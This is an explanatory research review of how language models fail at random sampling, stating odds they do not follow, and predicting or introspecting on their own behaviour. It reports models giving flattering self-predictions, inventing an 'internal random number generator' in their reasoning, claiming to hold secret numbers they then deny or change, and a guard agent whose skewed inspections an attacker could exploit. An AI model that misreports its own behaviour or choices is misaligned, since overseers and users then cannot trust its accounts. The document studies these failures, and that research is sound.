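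The layout of the answer also matters. For the same coin, Llama 3 switched too often (on 65 percent of flips) with spaces between the letters and too rarely (on 38 percent) without them. The alternation persisted when the prompt asked for other kinds of random sequence, such as dice rolls or random walks. It was strongest when the prompt asked the models to assign 20 patients to treatment or control, where Llama 3.1 switched 80 percent of the time.

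### Are the models copying people?

Leslie argues that people asked for a random number perform randomness, and that models imitate and exaggerate the performance. He compares the 28 percent of people who say 7 with test results from the consultancy Springboards, in which GPT answered 7 in 92 of 100 calls, Claude in 90 and Gemini in all 100.

That comparison overstates how much the models amplify the human preference for 7. The 28 percent is a share of people who each answered once, while each model's figure comes from asking that model many times. If you could ask the same person 100 times and erase their memory after each answer, they might say 7 nearly every time too.

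It's fairer to count each model as one respondent. Most of Ansari's tuned models answer 7, which is still far more agreement than people show, but models from the same few companies are hardly independent. Coin sequences give a better comparison because one person can produce a whole sequence. In those, the amplification is clear in most models, but not all.

Base models lean toward 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, and they partly avoid endpoints. Both habits suggest human text as a source. Only the tuned models avoid round numbers, but this could also come from people if the example replies used in tuning show the same habit.

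Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked for a more literal kind of copying by searching samples of four text collections, more than two million documents in all, for sequences of at least ten coin flips. They found only 13 genuine ones, all on a statistics question-and-answer site. In larger collections, most strings of H and T came from computer code, and an H was usually followed by another H, so a model that copied them would switch between H and T too rarely.

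The researchers gave models the first 4 or 10 flips of one of the models' own sequences and asked for the rest. The new flips matched the old ones only about half the time, as expected by chance. This suggests that the models weren't reciting stored sequences, though they could still have learned from other human text to alternate between heads and tails. The search also didn't cover the example replies used in instruction tuning.

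Llama 3 comes closest to repeating a memorized sequence. It began 638 of 655 sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, which a fair coin would do about once in 16 sequences. That opening wasn't unusually common in the text the researchers searched, and they couldn't find its source. Llama 3.1 splits text into the same tokens but doesn't favor that opening, so the difference must come from training.

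Such quirks matter to researchers who use models in place of human volunteers, a practice that Van Koevering and Kleinberg warn could distort their findings. If 100 runs of Llama 3 replaced 100 people, nearly everyone would seem to imagine the same first four flips.

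## The odds models state and the odds they follow

Most people know that a fair coin lands heads half the time, yet about 80 percent of them start an invented sequence of flips with heads. Language models also state odds that their answers don't follow. This gap is easier to measure in a model than in a person, because researchers can give a model the same odds hundreds of times and ask it either to pick one answer according to those odds or to state them.

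### Ten prompts for the same odds

Jang and colleagues tested ten prompts on GPT-4o, using each with the five requests they had used to compare base and tuned models: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin flip, a 70/30 split and two uneven five-way choices. Eight of the prompts ask for a single answer, and the researchers ran each of these 200 times per request in independent calls. The other two ask GPT-4o to describe the odds, either as a list of 20 answers in the right proportions or as probabilities in JSON, a structured text format.

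| What the prompt adds or asks for | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the request for one answer | 0.52 |
| A report of GPT-4o's own counts on this request | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions, with the odds restated | 0.48 |
| The counts and the odds, phrased as facts about "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| A warning about the bias and an instruction to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
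| Four reasoning steps to apply silently | 0.43 |
| A written procedure that uses a made-up random number | 0.48 |
| A list of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| The probabilities in JSON | 0.03 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would have an average total variation distance of 0.54, and most of the single-answer prompts barely improved on that. The silent reasoning steps did best, but about three quarters of their gain came from the coin, where the distance fell from 0.475 to 0.11. On the 70/30 split, the distance stayed at 0.30, the same as for always answering A.

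GPT-4o was given a report of its own counts for the choice from 1 to 5, which showed that 3 had come up in 94.5 percent of 200 runs, far from the target. The TV fell only from 0.743 to 0.655. A person given this report could avoid 3 next time and keep track of later answers. Independent calls have no memory of earlier answers, so the report can help only if it flattens the probabilities within a single call. If it just makes 3 less likely, another number can take its place, as 37 did when the prompt banned 42.

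The warning about bias seems to have had that effect on one of the five-way choices. The requested odds were 40 percent for each of the two outer options, 10 percent for each of their neighbors and zero for the middle one. With the warning, the TV rose from 0.60 to 0.78, which means that at least 78 percent of the answers went to the three inner options, instead of the requested 20 percent.

Examples didn't help much either, although they had helped the base models that Renda and colleagues tested in 2023. When given 20 shuffled answers in exactly the right proportions, GPT-4o still scored 0.50.

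#### What the two low scores measure

The two descriptive prompts give the model a different task from the other eight. With the JSON prompt, GPT-4o writes down probabilities and software draws the answers from them, so all of the randomness comes from the software.

With the list prompt, the model writes all 200 answers in ten lists of 20. For the choice from 1 to 5, the TV was exactly 0, so each number appeared 40 times. A fair generator would do that in about one of every 28,000 sets of 200 draws, so these lists, like the coin-flip lists, show only that the model can produce the right proportions.

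Asking for a list of two answers instead of one lowered the TV for the other requests, as it had for the coin. The TV was between 0.30 and 0.60 with one answer, and with two it fell to 0.24 for the choice from 1 to 5 and 0.06 for the 70/30 split. GPT-4o's pairs must have varied from call to call, because the same pair every time would have given a TV of at least 0.60 for the choice from 1 to 5 and at least 0.20 for the 70/30 split. Its single answers to these two requests hardly varied.

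Newer models also state the requested odds more accurately than they follow them. Jang and colleagues ran the list prompt and the plain request on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Across the five models and five requests, the lists never had a TV above 0.05, while single answers had a TV above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 cases. GPT-5.4's single answers came closest to the requested odds, with an average TV of 0.29. Claude gave the same answer every time on four of the five requests.

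Llama-3.1-8B could already describe odds before instruction tuning. The base version wrote lists with an average TV of 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the tuned version. Tuning left the lists about as good but made the single answers worse.

### When the prompt doesn't contain the odds

GPT-4o could have earned both low scores by copying. The prompt for the 70/30 request says that A should come up 70 percent of the time, so writing "A: 0.7, B: 0.3" takes no understanding of probability. Jang and colleagues accept that describing the odds is easier than following them and say that this is their point, because many applications rely on the harder task. But if the model is only copying, its descriptions don't show that it knows the odds any better than its answers suggest. Testing that requires a prompt that leaves out the odds and an independent measurement of them.

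Opinion surveys provide one. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. They describe a person to the model, ask a survey question, and treat the reply as that person's answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, each with five answers on an ordered scale. They then had GPT-4o estimate the American public's answers in two ways:

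- **Simulated respondents.** They wrote 100 one-sentence descriptions of people, giving race, sex, age, education, income and party, in the combinations that occur among Pew's respondents. GPT-4o answered each question once for each person, and the researchers pooled the 100 answers.
- **Described odds.** GPT-4o got each question once, with no person attached, and wrote the percentage of the public that would choose each answer.

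The simulated respondents had an average TV of 0.46 from Pew's results, compared with 0.22 for the described odds. Copying from the prompt can't explain this difference, since neither prompt contained the percentages. GPT-4o may have learned some of them from published polls, but it would still have been describing something it had learned.

The simulated people might have been the wrong mix for some questions, so the researchers replaced them with descriptions of people who had actually answered each question. The total variation distance (TV) was 0.484, slightly worse than before, though the difference could be chance. They also considered whether simulated respondents would work better on topics the model knows little about. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's described odds were furthest from Pew's, the simulated respondents were even further away, at 0.49 against 0.34 for the described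 odds.

#### How much the survey test shows

A TV of 0.22 is still a large error, since more than a fifth of the probability is on the wrong answers. Jang and colleagues also don't report how a flat guess of 20 percent for each answer would have scored. Public opinion is often divided, so any spread-out guess has an advantage over giving the same answer every time, whatever the model knows. Without the flat guess as a comparison, it's hard to say how much of the improvement from 0.46 to 0.22 reflects knowledge of American opinion.

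The survey test also differs from a coin flip in that repeating an answer isn't a mistake in itself, because a real person asked the same question twice will often give the same answer. The researchers put 20 of the questions to five of the simulated people, 50 times each. In 57 of the 100 combinations, GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times. But each simulated person is described by six facts, and people who share those facts can hold different opinions. Suppose 60 percent of the people who fit a description agree with a statement and 40 percent disagree. A model that always answers "agree" for that description matches the majority but leaves out everyone else. Pooling answers over many descriptions doesn't correct this if the model leaves out the minority each time.

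The 0.46 therefore combines two errors. The model doesn't vary its answers among people who fit the same description, and it may also be mistaken about how one description differs from another.

### Varying the prompt

Some simulations need an answer from each simulated person rather than a single set of percentages for the whole public. For these, Jang and colleagues propose changing the prompt from call to call. They call the method Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, after Lisa Argyle, whose group introduced simulated respondents of this kind in 2023.

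For each call, ordinary software randomly picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three places to put the description of the person. This gives 36 versions of the prompt, all with the same meaning. GPT-4o's answer to any one version usually varies little, but its answers can differ between versions. Choosing the version at random therefore produces varied answers.

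The TV from Pew's results fell from 0.46 to 0.36 at the same number of calls. On a subset of 13 questions, changing only the order of the options produced 60 percent of the gain, and changing only the phrasing produced 56 percent. Changing the position of the description added almost nothing. Meaningless changes, such as extra spaces and punctuation, produced 13 percent of the gain, and raising the temperature to 1.5 produced about 15 percent.

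When a model's answers are this concentrated, almost any extra spread will bring them closer to real opinion, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. They offer two kinds of evidence that the new spread isn't just noise. One is that the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans became more like the real ones. Across 25 questions, the simulation correctly showed which party agreed more 64 percent of the time before and 76 percent after. That is only three more questions, although the sizes of the differences also matched better.

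The other evidence is more useful because it compares a model's answers with the odds the model itself described. For Qwen3-8B, the TV between the pooled answers and the percentages the model wrote for the same questions fell from 0.507 to 0.291. The answers also ended up closer to those percentages than to a flat spread (0.360), whereas pure noise would have pushed them toward the flat spread. So a model's answers can move toward its described odds without any change to its weights, though in this case a large gap remained.

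Describing was still more accurate than varying the prompt for GPT-4o and for two of the three small open models that Jang and colleagues tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, varying the prompt was slightly more accurate, with a TV of 0.276 against 0.293, but the model returned usable percentages for only 96 of the 100 questions.

### Written percentages and option letters

Before these experiments, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution out of a model: reading its next-token probabilities, asking for a sequence of 30 answers, and asking it to write the distribution out. On coin flips, the next-token probabilities had an error that the 30-flip sequences and the written odds did not share. On opinion questions, the sequences matched people's opinions less well than the written odds did. The benchmark defines the percentage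 difference between how well those two match as the "knowledge-to-simulation gap".

*BehaviorBench* includes nine tasks that compare a model's distribution of answers with that of a group of people. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human results when they wrote the distribution out, but models built to predict human behavior tended to do better when researchers collected their individual answers. One of these, Centaur-70B, ranked second among all the models on collected answers and last on written distributions.

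This result fits the evidence that the kind of training matters. Training a model to produce the answers individual people give encourages it to spread its probabilities over those answers. But Centaur's last place might also mean that its training damaged its ability to state percentages when asked, so the reversal may not come entirely from better sampling.

#### When the top answers disagree

A model could state the right odds but exaggerate them when it answers, picking the most likely option too often. GPT-4o mostly did this on the 70/30 task. Surveys show a deeper disagreement between stated odds and answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three large open models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, as a typical member of each of 66 countries and regions. For every question, they compared the answer distribution, which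 is the network's probability for each option letter, with the percentages the model wrote when asked for the group's opinions.

The written percentages and the model's probabilities favored different options on 37 percent of the questions. Changing the temperature can't remove this disagreement, because dividing the logits by a positive constant doesn't change their order. If the written percentages put B first and the probabilities put A first, A will be the most likely answer at any temperature above zero and the only answer at zero.

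Some of these disagreements about which option came first may depend on only a percentage point or two, because the written percentages were spread very evenly, more so than the real opinions. The probabilities of the option letters were much more concentrated than either.

The written percentages matched the distribution of real opinions better than the option letters did. Liu and colleagues score the answers by how far they would have to move along the scale to match a country's, with 1 for a perfect match. The written percentages scored 0.843 to 0.875, and the option letters 0.765 to 0.804. Neither was clearly better at matching the most common answer in each country. The option letters did slightly better on Llama-3.1-70B (0.813 against 0.791), and the written percentages did on the other two models.

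Their study also gives a reason to be careful with scores for described odds, because a model can match a divided public just by spreading its percentages evenly. Liu and colleagues ranked countries by how closely their opinions matched the percentages OLMo-3.1-32B wrote when it wasn't asked to imagine any country. Mongolia came second, although the model has seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia's answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, and so are the percentages the model tends to write.

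Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{letters}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{written}}$$

They fit the weight $w$ on the option-letter probabilities, between 0 and 1, so that the mixture usually has the same top answer as the letters while staying as close as possible to the written percentages. Suppose the letters give A 90 percent and B 10 percent, and the written percentages are 40 for A and 60 for B. Any weight above 0.2 puts A first, and a weight of 0.25 gives a mixture of 52.5 percent A and 47.5 percent B.

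Across six models and three sets of survey questions, the mixture had the same top answer as the option letters 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the written percentages alone. However, it matched people's answers less closely, with the TV rising from 0.288 to 0.338. The method better summarizes what a model would say about a group, but it doesn't change the model, whose answers stay as concentrated as before.

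### A guard with four servers

A gap between the odds a model states and the odds it follows matters most when someone else can take advantage of it. Gu and colleagues gave three Gemini models the role of a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A, B, C or D, on each request. In the prompt, they told the agent to inspect each server with equal probability so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit it. They made 1,024 independent calls to each model.

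An attack succeeds if the agent inspects a different server. If the agent inspects server $i$ with probability $p_i$, an attack on that server succeeds with probability $1-p_i$. The attacker's best choice is the server that the agent inspects least, so the success rate is

$$1 - \min_i p_i$$

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than a quarter. The best the agent can do is to hold the attacker to 75 percent, and only an even spread achieves this. Gemini-3.1 Pro's inspections were far from even:

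| Server | Share of inspections | Success rate of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| B | 29.7% | 70.3% |
| C | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| D | 0.1% | 99.9% |

An attacker who always chose D would succeed 99.9 percent of the time, since D's share corresponds to one inspection in 1,024 calls. Attacking the least-inspected server would also succeed 99.9 percent of the time against Gemini-3.5 Flash, and 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini-3 Flash, which inspected that server in about 3.4 percent of calls.

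Gu and colleagues calculated these rates from the inspection counts, without running an attacker, and assumed that the attacker knows the agent's habits. An attacker who picked a server at random would succeed 75 percent of the time against any agent, however biased, because the success rates for the four servers always average 75 percent. But Gemini-3.1 Pro's habits would be easy to learn. Someone who watched 20 inspections would have a 94 percent chance of seeing only B and C, a result that a fair agent would produce about once in a million times.

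Gu and colleagues say that strong models can recognize that the best strategy is to inspect all servers equally often. The prompt states that strategy and the reason for it, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model could work it out alone. It does show that a model given both can still produce answers that leave two servers almost unguarded. West and Potts ran similar games, but their opponent read the model's probabilities directly, while this attacker would only need to watch the model's choices.

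### Reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, a reader can see where its answer departs from its stated plan. The best evidence comes from one of Jang and colleagues' ten prompts, a written procedure, because they could check each step against the next in 1,000 replies. The procedure has GPT-4o pick an option the way the decoder picks a token, except that GPT-4o makes up the random number itself.

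| Request | Lowest and highest number written | Answers that matched the number |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 split | 0.23 to 0.65 | 100% |
| Fair coin | 0.12 to 0.74 | 99.5% |
| Five-way, outer options likeliest | 0.12 to 0.82 | 97.5% |
| Even choice from 1 to 5 | 0.12 to 0.87 | 37.5% |
| Five-way, one option at 50% | 0.12 to 0.65 | 20% |

On the 70/30 split, GPT-4o planned to answer A for any number from 0 to 0.7. It followed that plan perfectly but answered A every time, because it never made up a number higher than 0.65. In all 1,000 replies, no number was below 0.12 or above 0.87, although a quarter of truly random numbers between 0 and 1 would be.

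GPT-4o failed at a different step on the even choice from 1 to 5 and the last five-way choice. It wrote down a number, but in most replies its answer wasn't the option that matched the number, so better random numbers alone wouldn't have fixed those replies.

Gu and colleagues found similar mismatches in models that reason before they answer. In one example, Gemini-2.5-Pro had to choose a digit from 0 to 9. According to the summary of its reasoning, it called an internal random number generator and got 3, but it answered 8. In another example, the summary ended with 1 but the answer was 4. The model had no tools in these tests, so the "internal generator" existed only in the text. The decoder did draw each token of the reasoning at random, but from the network's own skewed probabilities.

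These examples are weaker evidence than the 1,000 replies. Gu and colleagues mention several cases without counting how often they occur, and they show summaries of Gemini's reasoning, which may leave out a late change in the model's choice. They suggest that the models may be overthinking.

In another trace, the prompt included Gemini-2.5-Pro's last answer, 8, which the summary describes as irrelevant because each draw is independent. Across many such calls, though, each answer depended heavily on the previous one, with the model switching between 7 and either 1 or 2.

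In their visible replies, the Qwen3 models often describe a random draw correctly and then give a plausible-looking number instead of drawing one. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-8B explains that each number should have a probability of 1/100, suggests a Python function or a 100-sided die, and offers 42 as an example of a value that such a method might return. Qwen3-32B does the same with a decimal between 0 and 1, choosing 0.7421 because it looks like a random number generator's output.

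When asked for a random letter, Qwen3-14B worked through an old random number algorithm. It squared a starting number, took digits from the middle of the result, and converted them to the letter m. But it had chosen 1234 as the starting number, and the same steps from 1234 always lead to m. When Gu and colleagues had models make up a starting number before running such an algorithm, the models also tended to pick certain numbers.

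## What models report about their own choices

A model that writes out an even spread over 1 to 10 is describing what the request calls for. A user can also ask a model about its own behavior, such as how often it would answer 7 when asked for a random number in that range. For GPT-4o the correct answer is about 97 percent, which the prompt does not contain. Models also report on single choices, as when a chat assistant agrees to think of a number and then says it has one in mind. Researchers have tested both kinds of report.

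### Predicting their own answers

Binder and colleagues (2024) developed the method for testing models' predictions about their own behavior. In *Looking Inward*, they trained models to predict properties of their own replies, then checked whether each model predicted itself better than a different model could predict it.

A model can predict its own choices correctly from general knowledge of how models behave. Most chat models answer 7 when asked for a number from 1 to 10, so a model that guessed "mostly 7" would be right about itself and most others. For 1 to 100, the favorites differ (42 for GPT-4o, 47 for Claude Sonnet 4.5), so a guess based on models in general would often be wrong.

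In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behavior. In the task closest to "how often would you answer 7?", a model sees a prompt and estimates how often its replies would have a feature that a program can check, such as a keyword. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92 percent chance that its solution to a small programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five solutions did. If the true rate were 92 percent, a result that low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five solutions. Zeng and colleagues chose this example to show a failure, so it doesn't show how often models miss by that much.

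Each estimate scores 1 minus the squared error, so this one scores $1 - (0.92 - 0.20)^2 \approx 0.48$. A model that always answered 50 percent would never score below 0.75, because it could never be off by more than 0.5. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 0.767 on this task, so they may have done no better than if they had always answered 50 percent.

Zeng and colleagues adjust for easy questions by subtracting the score of a simple rule that uses the model's overall behavior but ignores the particular example. A score of 0 means no better than the rule, and the maximum is 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 18 models, averaging 0.147 over the nine tasks.

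### Self-knowledge or knowledge of AI in general

A model's prediction of its own behavior can be accurate without reflecting anything particular to that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine models, running three of them both with and without reasoning. They used nine behavioral tests, on topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and giving in to pushback. Each test has many conditions. In the pushback test, each condition is an academic subject, and the model's rate is how often it abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

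The model predicts its rate for each condition, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A score of 1 means they rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they are unrelated. A model that predicts the same rate everywhere scores 0, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it predicted that it would never give in on any subject.

| What the predictor sees | The model, asked about itself | The model, asked about AI agents in general | Someone else |
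|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (average of other models' predictions about themselves) |
| The model's record in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (average of other models' predictions about themselves) |

More information made models' predictions of their behavior more accurate, but asking them specifically about themselves did not. When a model was given the exact questions, its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its behavior about as well as its predictions about itself. The difference of 0.04 was within chance.

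The 0.35 in the last column overstates the advantage of other models, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their individual errors. In a fairer comparison, using one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behavior and at 0.25 with other models' behavior.

Models gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones, although the margin of error does not rule out a small improvement.

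Some of the tests could reveal little about a model's self-knowledge because the models behaved so similarly. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of measurable variation in a model's rates that the other models' average doesn't explain. This share was about 4 percent on a test of academic knowledge, because models find the same subjects hard, and about 97 percent on some tests of agents. By the same reasoning, asking a model how often it picks 7 when choosing a number from 1 to 10 would be a weak test of self-knowledge, and asking about its favorites from 1 to 100 would be a stronger one. None of these researchers asked either question.

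#### A result that points the other way

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) conclude that models have special access to their own behavior. Their tasks include predicting a particular word of the model's own next reply, and working out which of several similar questions led to one of its replies. The models had to do most of these tasks without writing out their reasoning. On average, they predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

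The two results can both be right because the tasks differ. A model predicting the second word of its reply to a question has the question as input, so it can run much of the same computation that would produce the reply. But no single computation produces a rate over dozens of different situations.

In another of their tests, GPT-5.2 read ethical dilemmas with two options, A and B, and forecast the probabilities it would give them after thinking the problem through. Its forecasts were closer to the later probabilities than its immediate judgments were. In the prompts that Naphade and colleagues published, the model writes those later probabilities at the end of its reasoning. The test therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can forecast the probabilities it will write, but it doesn't measure how often the model would choose A.

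### Training a model to predict itself

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four open models on records of their own behavior, and all four became better at predicting how readily they agree with statements. For Gemma-4-31B, the correlation rose from 0.76 to 0.95.

Training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. After one round, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions matched its old behavior (0.95) better than its new behavior (0.85). Llama-3.3-70B's behavior changed most, but its predictions matched its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74). These figures come from Blandfort and Pawar, who nevertheless give Llama-3.3-70B as the main example of a model that partly describes its old behavior.

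They then trained the models in the way Binder had, using 30,000 examples that each asked for a property of the model's next reply to one prompt. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of question rose from 46 to 74 percent, compared with 43 percent for always giving the most common answer. But its predictions of its own rates in the behavioral tests hardly improved, going from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models also improved on new kinds of question but hardly at all on predicting their rates.

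Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation they haven't tested. Information about the next reply is already in the network's activations while it processes the prompt, so training only has to connect it to the output. A rate over many situations isn't in the activations for any one prompt, so training can only teach it as a separate fact.

If they are right, a model might be able to learn to report how often it answers 7. The network computes the probability of 7 whenever it processes the request for a number, so this rate counts as a property of a single reply.

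Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B to predict their own behavior, and all three improved on average. They also trained the models to predict each other. Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did, but Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behavior better than the other model could. Because models didn't consistently have an advantage in predicting themselves, Zeng and colleagues don't treat the improvement as evidence of introspection.

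### Reports about temperature

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to estimate its own sampling temperature. When asked directly, it replied that it had no such setting or couldn't see it. But a model that writes a sentence and then examines it can sometimes correctly report whether its temperature is high or low.

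*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test of whether a model's report of its own temperature reflects self-knowledge. One model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature and judges which it was. Other models then judge the setting from the same prompt and sentence. If the writer has information the others lack, its judgments should be more accurate.

According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models' reports of their own temperature follow the style of the text. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature, whatever the actual setting. This makes sense because the temperature affects the network only through the tokens that the decoder draws, which any other reader can also see.

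### Thinking of a number

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a way to check a chat assistant's claim to have picked a secret number. They asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. The conversation continued with a reply confirming that the model had thought of one, then a question about whether the number was 1, which the model had to answer with yes or no. They ran this conversation 200 times, then did the same for each number from 2 to 10. Each run had no access to the others.

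Suppose the model does fix a number before the question arrives. It doesn't have to be the same number in every run, and some numbers can be more likely than others. Let $q(i)$ be the probability that the model has fixed the number $i$. An honest model says yes to "is it $i$?" exactly when it has fixed $i$, so its "yes" rate for $i$ is $q(i)$. In every run it has fixed one number and no other, so the probabilities add up to 1, and the "yes" rates must too:

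$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} P(\text{yes} \mid \text{is it } i?) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} q(i) = 1$$

A model that picked 7 in 80 percent of runs and 3 in the rest would say yes to 7 at a rate of 0.8, to 3 at a rate of 0.2, and never to any other number. A model that picked every number equally often would say yes to each at a rate of 0.1. The rates sum to 1 in both cases, so a bias toward 7 doesn't affect the test. The argument requires the number to be fixed before the question, because otherwise the question could influence the model's choice.

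Huang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025:

| Sum of the ten "yes" rates | Models |
|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-4o (May and November 2024 versions), GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 at 7 and 72 billion parameters |
| 0.005 to 0.045 | QwQ-32B, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 70B |
| 0.205 to 0.640 | o3-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 |
| 0.980 to 1.195 | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Llama 3.1 405B |

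The remaining model, o1-mini, has a listed sum of −0.005, which must be an error because a sum of rates can't be negative. A model that kept a number and answered honestly would say yes about 200 times in the 2,000 runs, but seven of the models never said yes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the models say "no" because any one guess is probably wrong. But a model that matched those odds would still say "yes" to each guess a tenth of the time, and its sum would be 1. The zeros look more like GPT-4o's answers in the 70/30 task, where it gave only the more likely answer.

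#### When the sum is close to 1

A sum of 1 doesn't prove that the model had a number in mind. A model without one would also reach 1 if it randomly said yes to a tenth of all guesses, or if it always said yes to 7 and no to everything else.

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance. Most of the sum came from 7, to which the model said yes in 60.5 percent of runs. If the model had been keeping a number in mind, the sum should have stayed near 1 for any range, but it was 2.18 for 1 to 3 (the model said yes to about 73 percent of guesses), 0.08 for 1 to 20, and 0 for 1 to 30. Huang and colleagues varied the range only for this model, so Llama 3.1 8B's sum of 0.980 could also be close to 1 by coincidence.

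### No choice, or a false answer about one

When the sum is far from 1, the model either hadn't fixed a number or had fixed one and answered falsely, and the counts don't show which. For example, a network that stored 7 in every run and always denied it would also score 0.

The network can't be holding 7 in one run and 3 in another, because it is a fixed function and every run has the same text up to the question, including the model's reply that it has a number.

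*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this argument with a similar game, in which the model is asked to secretly choose a number and reply only "DONE". The temperature is 0 until the user asks for the number, then above 0 for the answer. The answers can differ between runs even though everything before them is identical, so the difference must come from sampling the answer.

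The model could still lean strongly toward the same number in every run before the question is asked. But answering 7 every time wouldn't prove that it had settled on 7 by then, because the answer comes from the network's state after it has processed the question. Finding out would take the kind of intervention that Huang and Liu used on Qwen3, applied before the question arrives.

A model can pass a test of consistency even if it doesn't make its choice until the end. Huang, Sun and colleagues adapted a magic trick in which the user tells the model to think of four numbers, copy them, set one aside, and then shuffle and discard the rest until one is left. If the steps are followed correctly, the last number always matches the one set aside. Models that answered directly got a match in at most 26 percent of runs, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, got one in all 150. But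 because the trick works for any four numbers, R1 could have made them up after the final question and worked through the steps in its reasoning, so its success doesn't show that it had chosen them earlier.

### Secrets in longer games

In a guessing game, a model without a stored secret has to make each answer fit all its earlier ones. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99 and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then tried to find the number by asking yes-or-no questions. After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen, so the question never appeared in the game itself. They also ran the game with ten named things instead of numbers.

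| Model | Turns where the secret changed, numbers | Turns where the secret changed, named things |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

These models ran at temperature 0, so the decoder's random draws don't explain the changes. Reasoning made the number game worse for Seed and DeepSeek, but better for Claude, whose secret still changed on 71 percent of turns. (Claude couldn't run at temperature 0 with reasoning switched on.)

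GPT-4o's secret changed at least once in every game, but a player might not notice, since another model that checked its answers found no contradictions. Luo and colleagues call the answer in the copied conversation the model's belief, but it only shows what the model would say if asked at that point.

They also trained Qwen2.5-14B to keep that answer stable, and the share of turns where its secret changed fell from 37 to 14 percent. Its answers to the questions still contradicted each other in every game, so it had learned to name the same number without using it to answer them.

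### What private notes would change

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* why a model can't keep a freely chosen secret in an ordinary chat. Suppose the clues so far fit both "cat" and "bat", and the player guesses the letter C. The model should accept the guess if the word is "cat" and reject it if the word is "bat". But its input is the same conversation in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities to its possible replies, and those probabilities can't be right for both words.

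They claim their proof rules out every model that sees only the conversation, but it doesn't rule out a model that always makes the same choice. A model that used "cat" in every game wouldn't need to store the word, because its weights would determine it. Its replies could be perfectly consistent, and the word would be secret only from people who hadn't played before. The same is true of a model that always picks the number 7.

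Reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the software deletes it between turns, which Baldelli and colleagues say is standard in chat products. A model can choose a word while reasoning about its first reply, but the word is gone by the next turn. They found these failures in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In one of their test games, which has a practical use, the model plays a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student can practice diagnosis. If the illness changes during the conversation, the student may be learning from symptoms that don't belong together.

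Researchers tested whether a model keeps a stable secret by stopping a game partway through and making several copies of it. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was one particular word that fit the clues. A consistent model confirms the word it revealed and rejects the rest. Ordinary chat models of all sizes failed, as did systems that look up earlier parts of a conversation. Models became consistent when they had private notes, which the software saves and adds to the input on every turn.

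Notes would also change the result of the number-guessing test. If the model had written 7 in one run and 3 in another, its input would differ between the runs, so its answers could differ too. If it read its notes correctly and answered honestly, the "yes" rates would add up to 1.

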